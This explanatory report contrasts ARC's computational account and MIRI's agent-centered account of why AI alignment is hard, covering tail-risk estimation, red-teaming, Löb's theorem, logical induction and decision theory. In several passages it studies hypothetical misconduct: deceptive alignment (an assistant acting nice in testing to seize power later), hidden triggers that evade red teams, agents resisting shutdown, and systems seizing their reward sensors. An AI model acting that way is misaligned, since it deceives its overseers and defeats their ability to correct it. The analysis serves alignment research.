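# Two accounts of why AI alignment is hard: explaining computations (ARC) and understanding agents (MIRI)

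## The two accounts of the difficulty, and the terms they use

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to do what the people who build and use it intend. Researchers distinguish it from the problem of making the system capable. A chatbot that gives the approved answer to every question on an ethics exam has shown that it can produce those answers, but it may not act on them elsewhere. This difference between ability and behaviour matters more as developers let these systems carry out long tasks on real computers, and as the leading companies work towards systems that can do anything a person can do.

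Two nonprofit research organisations, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have given different accounts of why AI alignment is hard. ARC treats it mainly as a problem about computations. A trained AI system is an enormous calculation that nobody wrote by hand, and the core difficulty is to explain why it produces its outputs and to predict its outputs on untried inputs. MIRI long treated alignment as a problem about agents, meaning systems that pursue goals. On this view, the core difficulty is that we lack a sound theory of how such systems reason. This report uses "algorithmic framing" and "agent-centered framing" only as descriptive labels for these two views. Both organisations have changed their research programmes over the years.

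### How training works, and what a score leaves open

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers start with random values and adjust them automatically. They run the network on an example, compute a score for the output, and use a procedure called gradient descent to change each parameter slightly in the direction that would improve the score. They repeat this over a vast number of examples. For a chatbot, the score at first measures how well the network predicts the next word of existing text. Later rounds use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score estimates how highly human raters would judge a reply.

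Developers therefore choose the score and the examples, and gradient descent finds the computation. MIRI's *The Problem* describes networks made this way as "grown", in contrast to designed machines. It quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compares writing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution, where the designer understands the principle but may not understand the organism that results. Anyone can look inside the finished network, but according to MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, "all that is visible inside are trillions of numbers."

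A good training score does not determine how a network will behave later, for several reasons. First, the score is an average. If a network fails badly on one input in a billion and is trained on a hundred million examples, there is about a 90% chance that the failure never comes up in training and so never affects the score. Second, the score usually depends only on outputs. Two networks that give the same answers on every training example get the same score, even if they compute those answers differently and would give different answers on a new example.

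MIRI illustrates the second point with evolution. Natural selection in effect scored our ancestors on reproduction, and one result was a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutritious food until people invented junk food. Machine learning researchers call this kind of change a distribution shift. The distribution of inputs is the range of inputs a system receives and how often each occurs, and it shifts when the inputs the system receives later differ from those it was trained on. A network can then go wrong while doing exactly what it learned to do, because the conditions that made its behavior useful no longer hold.

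MIRI divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a score that captures what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting any particular goal into the network, given that training rewards behaviour and that behaviour could have many causes. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental.

### The two organisations

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, contributed foundational work on RLHF there. Christiano (2021) wrote in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* that he had left OpenAI in January and that the new organisation was just him for the time being, working on theory. ARC has stayed small, and its current staff list has five full-time researchers. One of its early projects, ARC Evals, became the separate organisation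 METR. Christiano later advised the US government on AI, and in 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director, with Jacob Hilton as vice president of research. ARC's stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests, and since 2021 its work has moved towards explaining and estimating what trained networks compute. Much of that work is theoretical. ARC's researchers are dissatisfied with a proposed method once they can tell a plausible story about how it would eventually fail, and they accept that they may miss methods that would work on realistic networks.

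MIRI is two decades older than ARC. By its own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards AI smarter than people. Within about three years Yudkowsky realized that aligning such AI with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It took its present name in 2013. From then until 2018 its researchers concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents that reason about themselves and about a world they belong to. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, was the main author of the 2015 research agenda. By 2020 MIRI's leaders had come to doubt that this work, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. MIRI now spends much of its effort trying to persuade governments and the public to halt the development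 of superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in every important activity, until someone has solved alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares made that case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### One failure in a billion

An example helps show where the two accounts agree and differ. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) imagines an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. An output counts as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, such as a suggestion to build a doomsday device. Suppose the assistant makes a catastrophic suggestion on one project description in a billion and gives good advice on all the rest. Suppose too that testers have a program that recognises every catastrophic suggestion. ARC makes a weaker version of this assumption to keep the example simple,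 and says it does not yet know how to build such a detector.

The obvious test is sampling: draw inputs at random, run the system on them, and average the results to estimate how it behaves in general. Each draw misses the failure with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹. A million independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.001) ≈ 0.999.

So the dangerous assistant has about a 99.9% chance of passing all of a million tests, and a perfectly safe assistant always passes them all. If a tester initially thought she was equally likely to have either one, then after a million clean results she should still think there is about a 49.97% chance that she has the dangerous one. Even after a billion tests, there is a 37% chance that the dangerous assistant has not failed, and it takes about three billion tests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. If the true failure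 rate were one in a trillion, she would need a thousand times as many tests.

A failure this rare can still matter, partly because of the number of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, the assistant would fail about once a day.

Hilton's October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* gives distribution shift as the main reason to care about such tiny probabilities. His example is a model that, unknown to its developers, checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves as they want before 2032 and does something completely different from then on. Testers today would need an input that made the check detect 2032, and perhaps one random input in a billion would do that. In 2032 almost any ordinary input would, so the failure rate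 would rise from one in a billion to nearly 100% without any change to the model's parameters.

Testers can also search for bad inputs instead of drawing inputs at random. Developers give this job to a "red team" and then train the model until the inputs it finds no longer cause trouble, which is called adversarial training. ARC describes three ways a catastrophic input can survive this process: ordinary users may enter inputs that the red team never considered, attackers may search with more resources than the red team had, and an intelligent system may avoid acting catastrophically whenever it suspects that it is in training. Hilton adds an example using hash functions, which are quick to compute but very hard to run backwards. If a network behaved badly only on inputs whose hashes began with a long string of zeros, a red team could know this and still be unable to produce such an input.

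### The same model under each account

Under the algorithmic framing, the question about this assistant is what in its computation produces the rare output, and how often. Hilton suggests that someone looking inside the 2032 model might find, say, three neurons (single units of the network), one checking the president's name and the others checking other details, and see that the model behaves badly if all three fire at once. If each fires on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, all three fire together on one input in a billion. Someone could work that out without finding an input that makes all three fire. The question does not assume that the assistant has goals. It is the same whether the rare output comes from a stored plan or from an unlucky interaction between pieces of arithmetic that serve no purpose together.

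MIRI asks what the system is pursuing, and why something with that aim would behave well when tested. An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effects on something it can be said to want. Wanting in this sense doesn't require feelings. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plans as soon as something blocks them. The standard idealization of an agent is an expected utility maximizer. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is by the agent's standards. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times the probability that the action leads to it. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

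Suppose that the engineering assistant is an agent with an aim its developers never intended, and that it assigns a utility of 100 to achieving that aim and 0 to anything else. If it pursues the aim openly during testing, the developers will notice and retrain it, so its chance of success is perhaps 1%, for an expected utility of 1. If it gives good advice until it is in wide use and then acts, its chance is perhaps 30%, for an expected utility of 30. (The percentages are invented; only their order matters.) It therefore gives good advice during testing. An assistant that really wanted to help engineers would give the same advice, so test scores could not distinguish the two. This is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects that to serve other aims later. MIRI describes the strategy as "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power",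 and thinks it is so obvious that a superintelligence would certainly find it. On this view, the system's aims shape its test results, so running more tests of the same kind would not help the tester find out what those aims are.

ARC also takes deceptive alignment seriously. A deceptive model has to judge whether it is in training or deployed, and it will probably sometimes be wrong. It should therefore behave catastrophically slightly more often than a benign model. Even if sampling never revealed this difference, a good enough estimate of the rate would. ARC would estimate how often a given network behaves catastrophically, while an agent-centered researcher would start with a theory of when and why a goal-directed system does so at all.

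Both sides think AI is dangerous, but their estimates of the risk differ widely. Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he gives a similar overall probability of an AI takeover. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The two sides also agree on much of the cause. Christiano writes that the incomprehensibility of neural networks is at the root of the alignment problem, and MIRI also complains about the incomprehensibility of systems that nobody designed.

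Christiano and MIRI disagree about what one would need to understand first. Christiano thinks it is why a given network does well on its training inputs. He argues that this understanding would let one predict when the network's good behaviour would fail, for example because it tells the truth only while it believes it is in training. MIRI expects much less from tools for reading networks, even effective ones. It thinks the planning and persistence that would make a superintelligence dangerous would also make it useful, so an inspector would find no separate "badness" circuit to remove. MIRI says researchers lack a theory of intelligence that connects how a system behaves in training to how it will behave once it has real power, and that they could run the decisive test of any such theory only once.

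## 2013 to 2018: MIRI studies ideal agents that reason about themselves

MIRI was already arguing that researchers lack a theory of intelligence before chatbots could hold a conversation, and for several years its own researchers tried to supply one. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the research plan, which had three challenges. The first was to design an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, and the second was to specify goals worth pursuing. The third was to ensure that the agent keeps cooperating with its programmers while they correct it, since the first versions will contain mistakes.

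Most of the agenda concerns the first challenge, which offered the most problems that researchers could start on immediately. Soares and Fallenstein divide it into four topics. The first is how an agent should model a world that it is part of. The second is decision theory, the study of which action counts as best. The third is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. The fourth is how to reason about an agent smarter than oneself, which they call Vingean reflection after Vernor Vinge, a writer who stressed how hard such an agent is for people to predict.

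On the challenge of correction, Soares and Fallenstein discuss a small puzzle called the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a motive to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. Penalizing deception doesn't seem to solve the problem, because an agent with a reason to resist shutdown would search for behaviour that falls just outside the definition of deception. On the challenge of goals, they propose that agents learn what people value from examples.

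### Why theory was supposed to come first

The agenda's case against relying on tests starts with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. In 2002 they used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, to evolve a circuit that oscillates. The winning design used the printed tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would never have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expect a superintelligent system to find far stranger shortcuts, and they conclude that passing even a great many tests is not enough. The builders also need to know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. Understanding why a particular system would work has to wait until such systems exist, but Soares and Fallenstein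 thought researchers could start defining the problem immediately.

They illustrate this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside, because a machine moves by necessity and no move in chess follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player, which would draw the tree of all possible moves and replies, then work backwards from the final positions. No computer can search the whole tree, but Shannon's description gave programmers an ideal to approximate. Without it, they would have had trouble explaining why they should trust a shortcut. MIRI wanted a similar description of ideal general intelligence. The analogy assumes that such an ideal can be described as compactly as Shannon's chess player, and outside critics soon questioned that assumption.

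Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which means proving software correct, because many people were already working on it. They chose problems that they thought people could not safely hand over to AI systems later. For example, a system with poor vision could still help improve computer vision, but a system with reasons to deceive its makers could not be trusted to work on preventing deception. They concede that a good theory of reasoning might help people build powerful AI as well as safe AI, but they reply that people might not need the theory to build powerful AI. Systems made from poorly understood methods could become superintelligent, and it would then be too late to work out what those methods had been approximating.

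### Trusting a successor

MIRI's best-known early result is that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot justify trusting a smarter version of itself by arguing "my successor reasons the way I do, and my reasoning is sound". This is the obvious argument for an AI system to use when it considers building such a successor. The system needs some general reason for trust because it cannot foresee everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would not be smarter.

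The obstacle comes from a theorem in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system of axioms and proofs strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the claim that T proves the sentence φ. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "□φ → φ", then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can already prove. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and we add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove φ, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is itself consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so "φ is false" contradicts T, and T proves φ.

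Now apply this to an agent that takes an action only when T proves the action safe.

1. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. To go ahead, it needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It cannot go through the successor's actions one at a time, so it argues in general terms. The successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
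3. To get from there to "b is safe", the agent needs T to prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", and it needs this for every possible b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that sentence about b only if T already proves that b is safe. If T proved it for every b, T would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones.

So as long as T is reliable, the agent never finds the proof it needs, and it rejects the successor however good it is. An agent deciding whether to keep running its current code tomorrow has the same problem, because tomorrow's version also acts on proofs in T. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

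Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on this problem in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. The title refers to agents that approve near-copies of themselves, which then approve further copies, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The simplest repair is a ladder of systems that starts with ordinary arithmetic, T₀. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent using T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈, but the hundredth descendant uses T₀ and can't approve any successor. Each generation also reasons with weaker mathematics than its parent, although self-modification is supposed to improve the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle, and they left open how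 an agent that deals in probabilities should decide whether to change itself.

Another partial repair came from Christiano, eight years before he founded ARC. In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own definition of truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes a "loophole" that lets a language refer to the probabilities of its own sentences. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out the result, and their paper was later titled *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. In his post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky recalls that the four of them spent a week-long workshop proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea could not work, then reached a promising version the day after the workshop was due to end.

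Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Suppose a reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives the sentence 29%, it knows that the sentence is true and should be certain of it. If it gives the sentence 30% or more, it knows that the sentence is false and should give it zero. No exact value works. Christiano's principle therefore asks for slightly less than exact self-knowledge. For any sentence φ and any numbers a and b,

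if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The reasoner is certain that the probability it assigns to a sentence lies inside any interval around the true value, however narrow, but it is never certain of the exact value. It can then give the troublesome sentence a probability of exactly 30%. It is sure that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it thinks there is a 30% chance that the probability is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it is not. This is consistent because the sentence claims that its own probability is below 30%.

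The result was good mathematics, but as Yudkowsky said at the time, it did not remove the obstacle. A fixed-point theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them, and nobody had yet worked out how a self-modifying agent would use them. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda reports that many of the old difficulties reappear in early probabilistic logics. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities, but according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), he did not show that such agents would preserve their own properties. The paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

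One objection is that nobody builds AI systems that act only on formal proofs. Soares and Fallenstein reply that people use formal proof when they need extreme reliability, as with autopilot software, and that an AI system might do the same before rewriting itself. They also treat logic as a convenient setting for studying a wider problem. The reply is reasonable for 2014, but the theorem in its strict form applies to none of the neural networks that companies later built. The question of how anyone can justify trusting a reasoner whose steps they cannot check still applies to those networks, and Löb's theorem rules out only one answer to it.

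### Logical induction: a market in mathematical claims

Even without Löb's theorem, a realistic agent would have to act on claims it has not proved. Ordinary probability theory does not help with these claims, because it in effect assumes that the reasoner has already done all the mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. You may not know whether it is a 7, but the answer follows from the definition of π. Under the rules of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner that follows these rules must therefore be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2.

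An agent that predicts what a program will do, or what follows from its own plan, usually has to guess at an answer that is already determined but that it hasn't computed, like someone guessing a digit of π. MIRI regarded this as unavoidable for an agent inside the world it reasons about. Christiano also worked on this problem, and in 2014 MIRI published a technical report he wrote on it.

Logical induction treats probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 40%, traders can buy or sell its share for 40 cents. The traders are computer programs that must work out their trades in polynomial time, meaning that each program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. The reasoner sets new prices each day while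 a slow process proves theorems one after another.

Traders can exploit some badly chosen prices. Suppose the reasoner prices "program X outputs 0" at 60 cents and "program X outputs 1" at 70 cents. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.30 and pays out at most $1, since at most one of the sentences can be true. She gains at least 30 cents without knowing anything about what X does. Or suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every n. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share for each digit receives 50 cents and pays out 10 cents per share on average. After a thousand digits she is about $400 ahead, and her profit keeps growing.

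The logical induction criterion rules out profits like these. Since nobody yet knows which unproved sentences are true, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with basic logic and the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if her possible losses are bounded while her possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves, as its central theorem, that a computer can calculate such a sequence, whatever process supplies the theorems. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only when someone proved a sentence would price only provability. Because the criterion uses every consistent assignment, a sentence that nobody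 can ever prove or refute can still have a sensible price.

The algorithm merges a list of traders into a single "supertrader", which takes more of them into account as the days pass. For any trader, the algorithm can find prices at which she does not want to trade. Each day it sets prices that leave the supertrader with nothing to gain, so no trader on the list gains without limit.

Many other properties follow from this one requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen features that philosophers and logicians have wanted from reasoning of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that it has ten more. The probabilities become consistent in the limit. If the truth of a series of statements follows a pattern that can be recognized efficiently, the prices come to reflect that pattern, often long before the statements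 are proved. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A logical inductor also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, without paradox, and expects its future beliefs to be better than its present ones. This resembles the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof-based agent, but it is probabilistic and concerns beliefs, and it doesn't settle which successor to build.

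No computable method that is consistent in the limit can have one of the remaining features, which is to become certain of a general law as it sees more and more of the law's instances. The algorithm also lacks two others, since it wastes computing resources and has no way of deciding which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

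The guarantees also hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days, so one could set every price to 50 cents for the first million days and still satisfy the definition. Someone who wants to know today how likely a particular program is to misbehave cannot get the answer from the theorem. ARC later wanted estimates for particular computations, within a computational budget one could state in advance, and so needed something different.

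### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

An agent with good beliefs still needs a way to choose what to do. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already left when the agent chooses.

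If the agent takes only box B, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled it, so the expected payoff is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

If the agent takes both, box B is probably empty, and the expected payoff is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theory recommends choosing by these figures, which treat the choice as evidence about what is in box B. Causal decision theory considers only the effects of the choice, and the choice can't change what is already in the box. If q is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. So a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

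Evidential decision theory does badly on other problems. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Someone who would enjoy smoking has no reason to abstain, because abstaining cannot remove the lesion. An evidential decision theorist abstains anyway, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

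Functional decision theory is meant to get both cases right. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed rule that turns beliefs and goals into an action, and ask which output would have the best results. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both display 7336, although neither affects the other. A good predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so when the agent imagines the function giving a different answer, she should imagine the prediction changing too. The lesion contains no such model, so she should imagine it staying the same. A functional decision theorist therefore takes one box and smokes.

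In all three theories, the agent maximizes expected utility, but the theories differ in what she holds fixed when she imagines acting differently. In causal decision theory, she imagines changing her physical act and its effects. In functional decision theory, she imagines changing the output of her decision function and everything that depends on that output, including copies of her and accurate predictions of her choice.

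Functional decision theory also does better than causal and evidential decision theory in a third kind of case. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he believes she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce the promise, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count death as a loss of $1,000,000. An agent who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent who would not pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Functional decision theory tells her to pay once she is in the city. Causal and evidential decision theory both tell her to keep the money, so the driver usually leaves their followers in the desert.

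The standard defence of taking both boxes is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that a theory of rationality need not do well when someone pays people to be irrational. A predictor could equally reward people who always choose the first option in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for how they decide, but Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do, and anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. A causal decision theorist can agree that one-boxers end up richer and still hold that, with the boxes already filled, it is a mistake to leave the $1,000 behind. The remaining disagreement is about whether a theory of choice should be judged by its payoffs.

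The more serious gap is technical, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge it. If the agent's decision function outputs "take one box", then "suppose it outputs 'take both'" is a logical impossibility, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Functional decision theory needs an account of what would follow from such a supposition, and they consider no existing account satisfactory. They point out that mathematicians reason well enough about what would be true if some unsolved conjecture were false. That is evidence that a method is possible, but a program would need the method itself.

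These puzzles matter to MIRI because software is easy to copy and, in principle, to predict. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, each copy defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does, so both get $1,000. An agent that knows its copy will make the same choice can see that either both will cooperate or both will defect, so it cooperates. The agenda also includes harder cases, in which the opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language or makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

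By 2014, Bárász, Christiano and others had made some progress on this with programs that can read each other's code. One of their programs cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Against a program that always defects, it finds no such proof and defects. Two copies of it cooperate if they have enough time to search for proofs, even though each copy's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem. Let C be the claim that both copies cooperate. If C is provable, each copy will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and C will be true. The copies' formal system can prove that last sentence, so by Löb's theorem it also proves C.

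Soares and Fallenstein thought that the causal approach might be good enough to build a smarter-than-human system, and that such a system could act badly in cases like these even if its goals were right. That concern applies to systems whose designers choose their decision rule. Developers who train a network do not choose one directly, and the agenda leaves open what rule, if any, training would produce.

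### Embedded agency

In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, presented these separate problems as parts of one problem called embedded agency. In a comment on the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant describes the change as mostly a repackaging. The earlier agenda was a list of things MIRI wished it understood about aligning AI, and the new version treated the same items as aspects of one mystery about the world.

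The best-known standard model of an ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It stands outside its environment, like a player with a game controller. It receives observations and sends back actions, but nothing in the environment can damage or alter it. A real agent, by contrast, is made of the same material as everything around it. It is smaller than the world it has to model, other things in that world can copy or damage it, and it may change its own workings. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four subproblems.

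**Decision theory.** A player outside the game can ask what would happen after each move, but an agent that knows its own code has a harder time imagining moves that it won't make. Suppose a program can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and chooses by looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the program proves S, it takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the program never takes the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if S is provable, S is true", and by Löb's theorem it can prove S. If it finds that proof first, it takes the $5 because of a claim about the $10 that is true only because the program never takes it.

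**Embedded world-models.** The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the agent, so it must leave things out, and the agent may later replace it with a better one. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a system whose goal is to make diamond, which its designers define as a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. If the system comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, its model may no longer contain anything that matches the designers' "atom". Its goal then refers to nothing unless it has a way to find diamonds in the new model. Rewarding the system for what it observes avoids this problem but creates another, because the surest way to get the observations that earn reward may be to take control of the sensors.

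**Robust delegation.** An agent often has to hand its goals to something more capable than itself, whether a successor it builds or a later version of itself. People who build advanced AI are in the same position. This problem includes the Löbian obstacle and the problem of teaching values by example. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a training set that labels scenes of happy people as good and scenes of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits the labels may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and a capable system following that rule might build many smiling animatronic figures.

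**Subsystem alignment.** An agent has parts, and some parts may work against the whole. For example, an agent that needs weather forecasts might search through a vast number of programs and keep the one with the best record. Nothing in the search prevents that program from being an agent with its own aims, which forecasts accurately because accurate forecasts keep it in use. This is deceptive alignment again, with the agent in the position the human developers were in with the engineering assistant. Subsystem alignment has no corresponding topic in the 2014 agenda. Of the four subproblems, it is the closest to neural network training, which is also a search that keeps whatever scores well.

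### MIRI's case for the programme, and its three eras

None of this work produced a method for making an actual AI system safe, and MIRI did not claim that it had. MIRI justified the work mainly as what it called deconfusion. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) traces the argument through the writings of several MIRI researchers. People were once so confused about infinity and electromagnetism that they did not know which questions made sense, until they found concepts that let them think clearly. On this view, people are now similarly confused about minds, agents and what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Until that changes, they cannot say precisely what they are trying to build, let alone check that they have built it. MIRI compared this to trying to fly a rocket to the Moon before the invention of calculus or Newtonian physics.

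Under this argument, a partial gain in clarity would count as success, so an exact final theory isn't required. That makes the argument easier to defend but harder to test. Rice and Manheim found that supporters of the work made different claims. Some held only that it would be somewhat useful. Others expected an exact theory that people could use to build a safe agent, or one that would predict the behaviour of any agent, including agents that nobody designed by hand. A theory that could predict any agent's behaviour would have to cover the trained networks that ARC later set out to explain, and nothing MIRI produced in these years came close to doing that.

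Garrabrant says agent foundations relates to other alignment research as science relates to engineering. As an illustration, he describes a puzzle he once gave Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about getting a group of very simple robots to explore any maze. Hubinger proposed solutions, looked for mazes where they failed, and fixed the faults. Garrabrant's own approach was to prove whatever he could about the robots until he had proved enough to solve the problem. ARC works much more like Hubinger, proposing a method and then looking for a plausible story of how it could fail. Garrabrant accepts that his approach is useful mainly if there is plenty of time, and he thinks it is more likely to remain useful after large changes in how people build AI.

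Garrabrant later divided MIRI's research on agents into three eras, each named after a person: Yudkowsky's from 2001 to 2013, Fallenstein's from 2014 to 2016, and his own from 2017. The people involved changed almost completely each time, and the emphasis moved from self-reference in 2014 to embeddedness and then to abstraction, the question of how a small model can leave out most of the world and still be useful. He nevertheless thinks all three groups were studying agency in general, and that this explains the many papers about agents that act on proofs. He says MIRI's researchers never expected real AI to work that way, but studied these agents because they were the ones they could prove anything about.

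John Wentworth, who works on a general theory of agency outside MIRI, disagreed with part of this. He thought MIRI had such a theory in mind but had rarely pursued it directly because it concentrated on self-reference, so its slow progress was weak evidence that the theory is hard to find. Garrabrant replied that MIRI's record should count as at least half as much evidence as if it had pursued exactly Wentworth's goal. He added that this was not much evidence either way, since over the previous decade MIRI had employed an average of about four researchers whose public work on agent foundations outsiders could judge.

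## 2016 to 2021: Christiano sets the theory of agents aside

Christiano had worked on MIRI's problems of self-trust, logical uncertainty and programs that read each other's code. But from 2016 he argued that alignment research should start elsewhere. People might well build powerful AI by training networks, and he thought researchers could study the dangers of such networks without first working out how an ideal agent reasons.

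In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes his thinking as changing gradually over about ten years, from a point where he felt "kind of hopeless". The first idea that helped was indirect normativity, which defines an AI's goal as whatever people would conclude after a specified process of reflection, so that nobody has to write the conclusion down in advance. He then turned from judging outcomes to judging an AI's actions, and came to think that AI assistants could help people judge actions too complicated for them to assess alone. Later he saw that these ideas looked practical for ordinary machine learning. Most of these steps concern what people can check, and none requires a finished theory of the agent they are checking.

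### Aligning AI that nobody understands any better

Christiano made the case in his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. AGI would be prosaic if people built it without discovering "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence", a phrase that AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* quotes in its definition. In practice that means scaling up existing learning methods with more computation and data.

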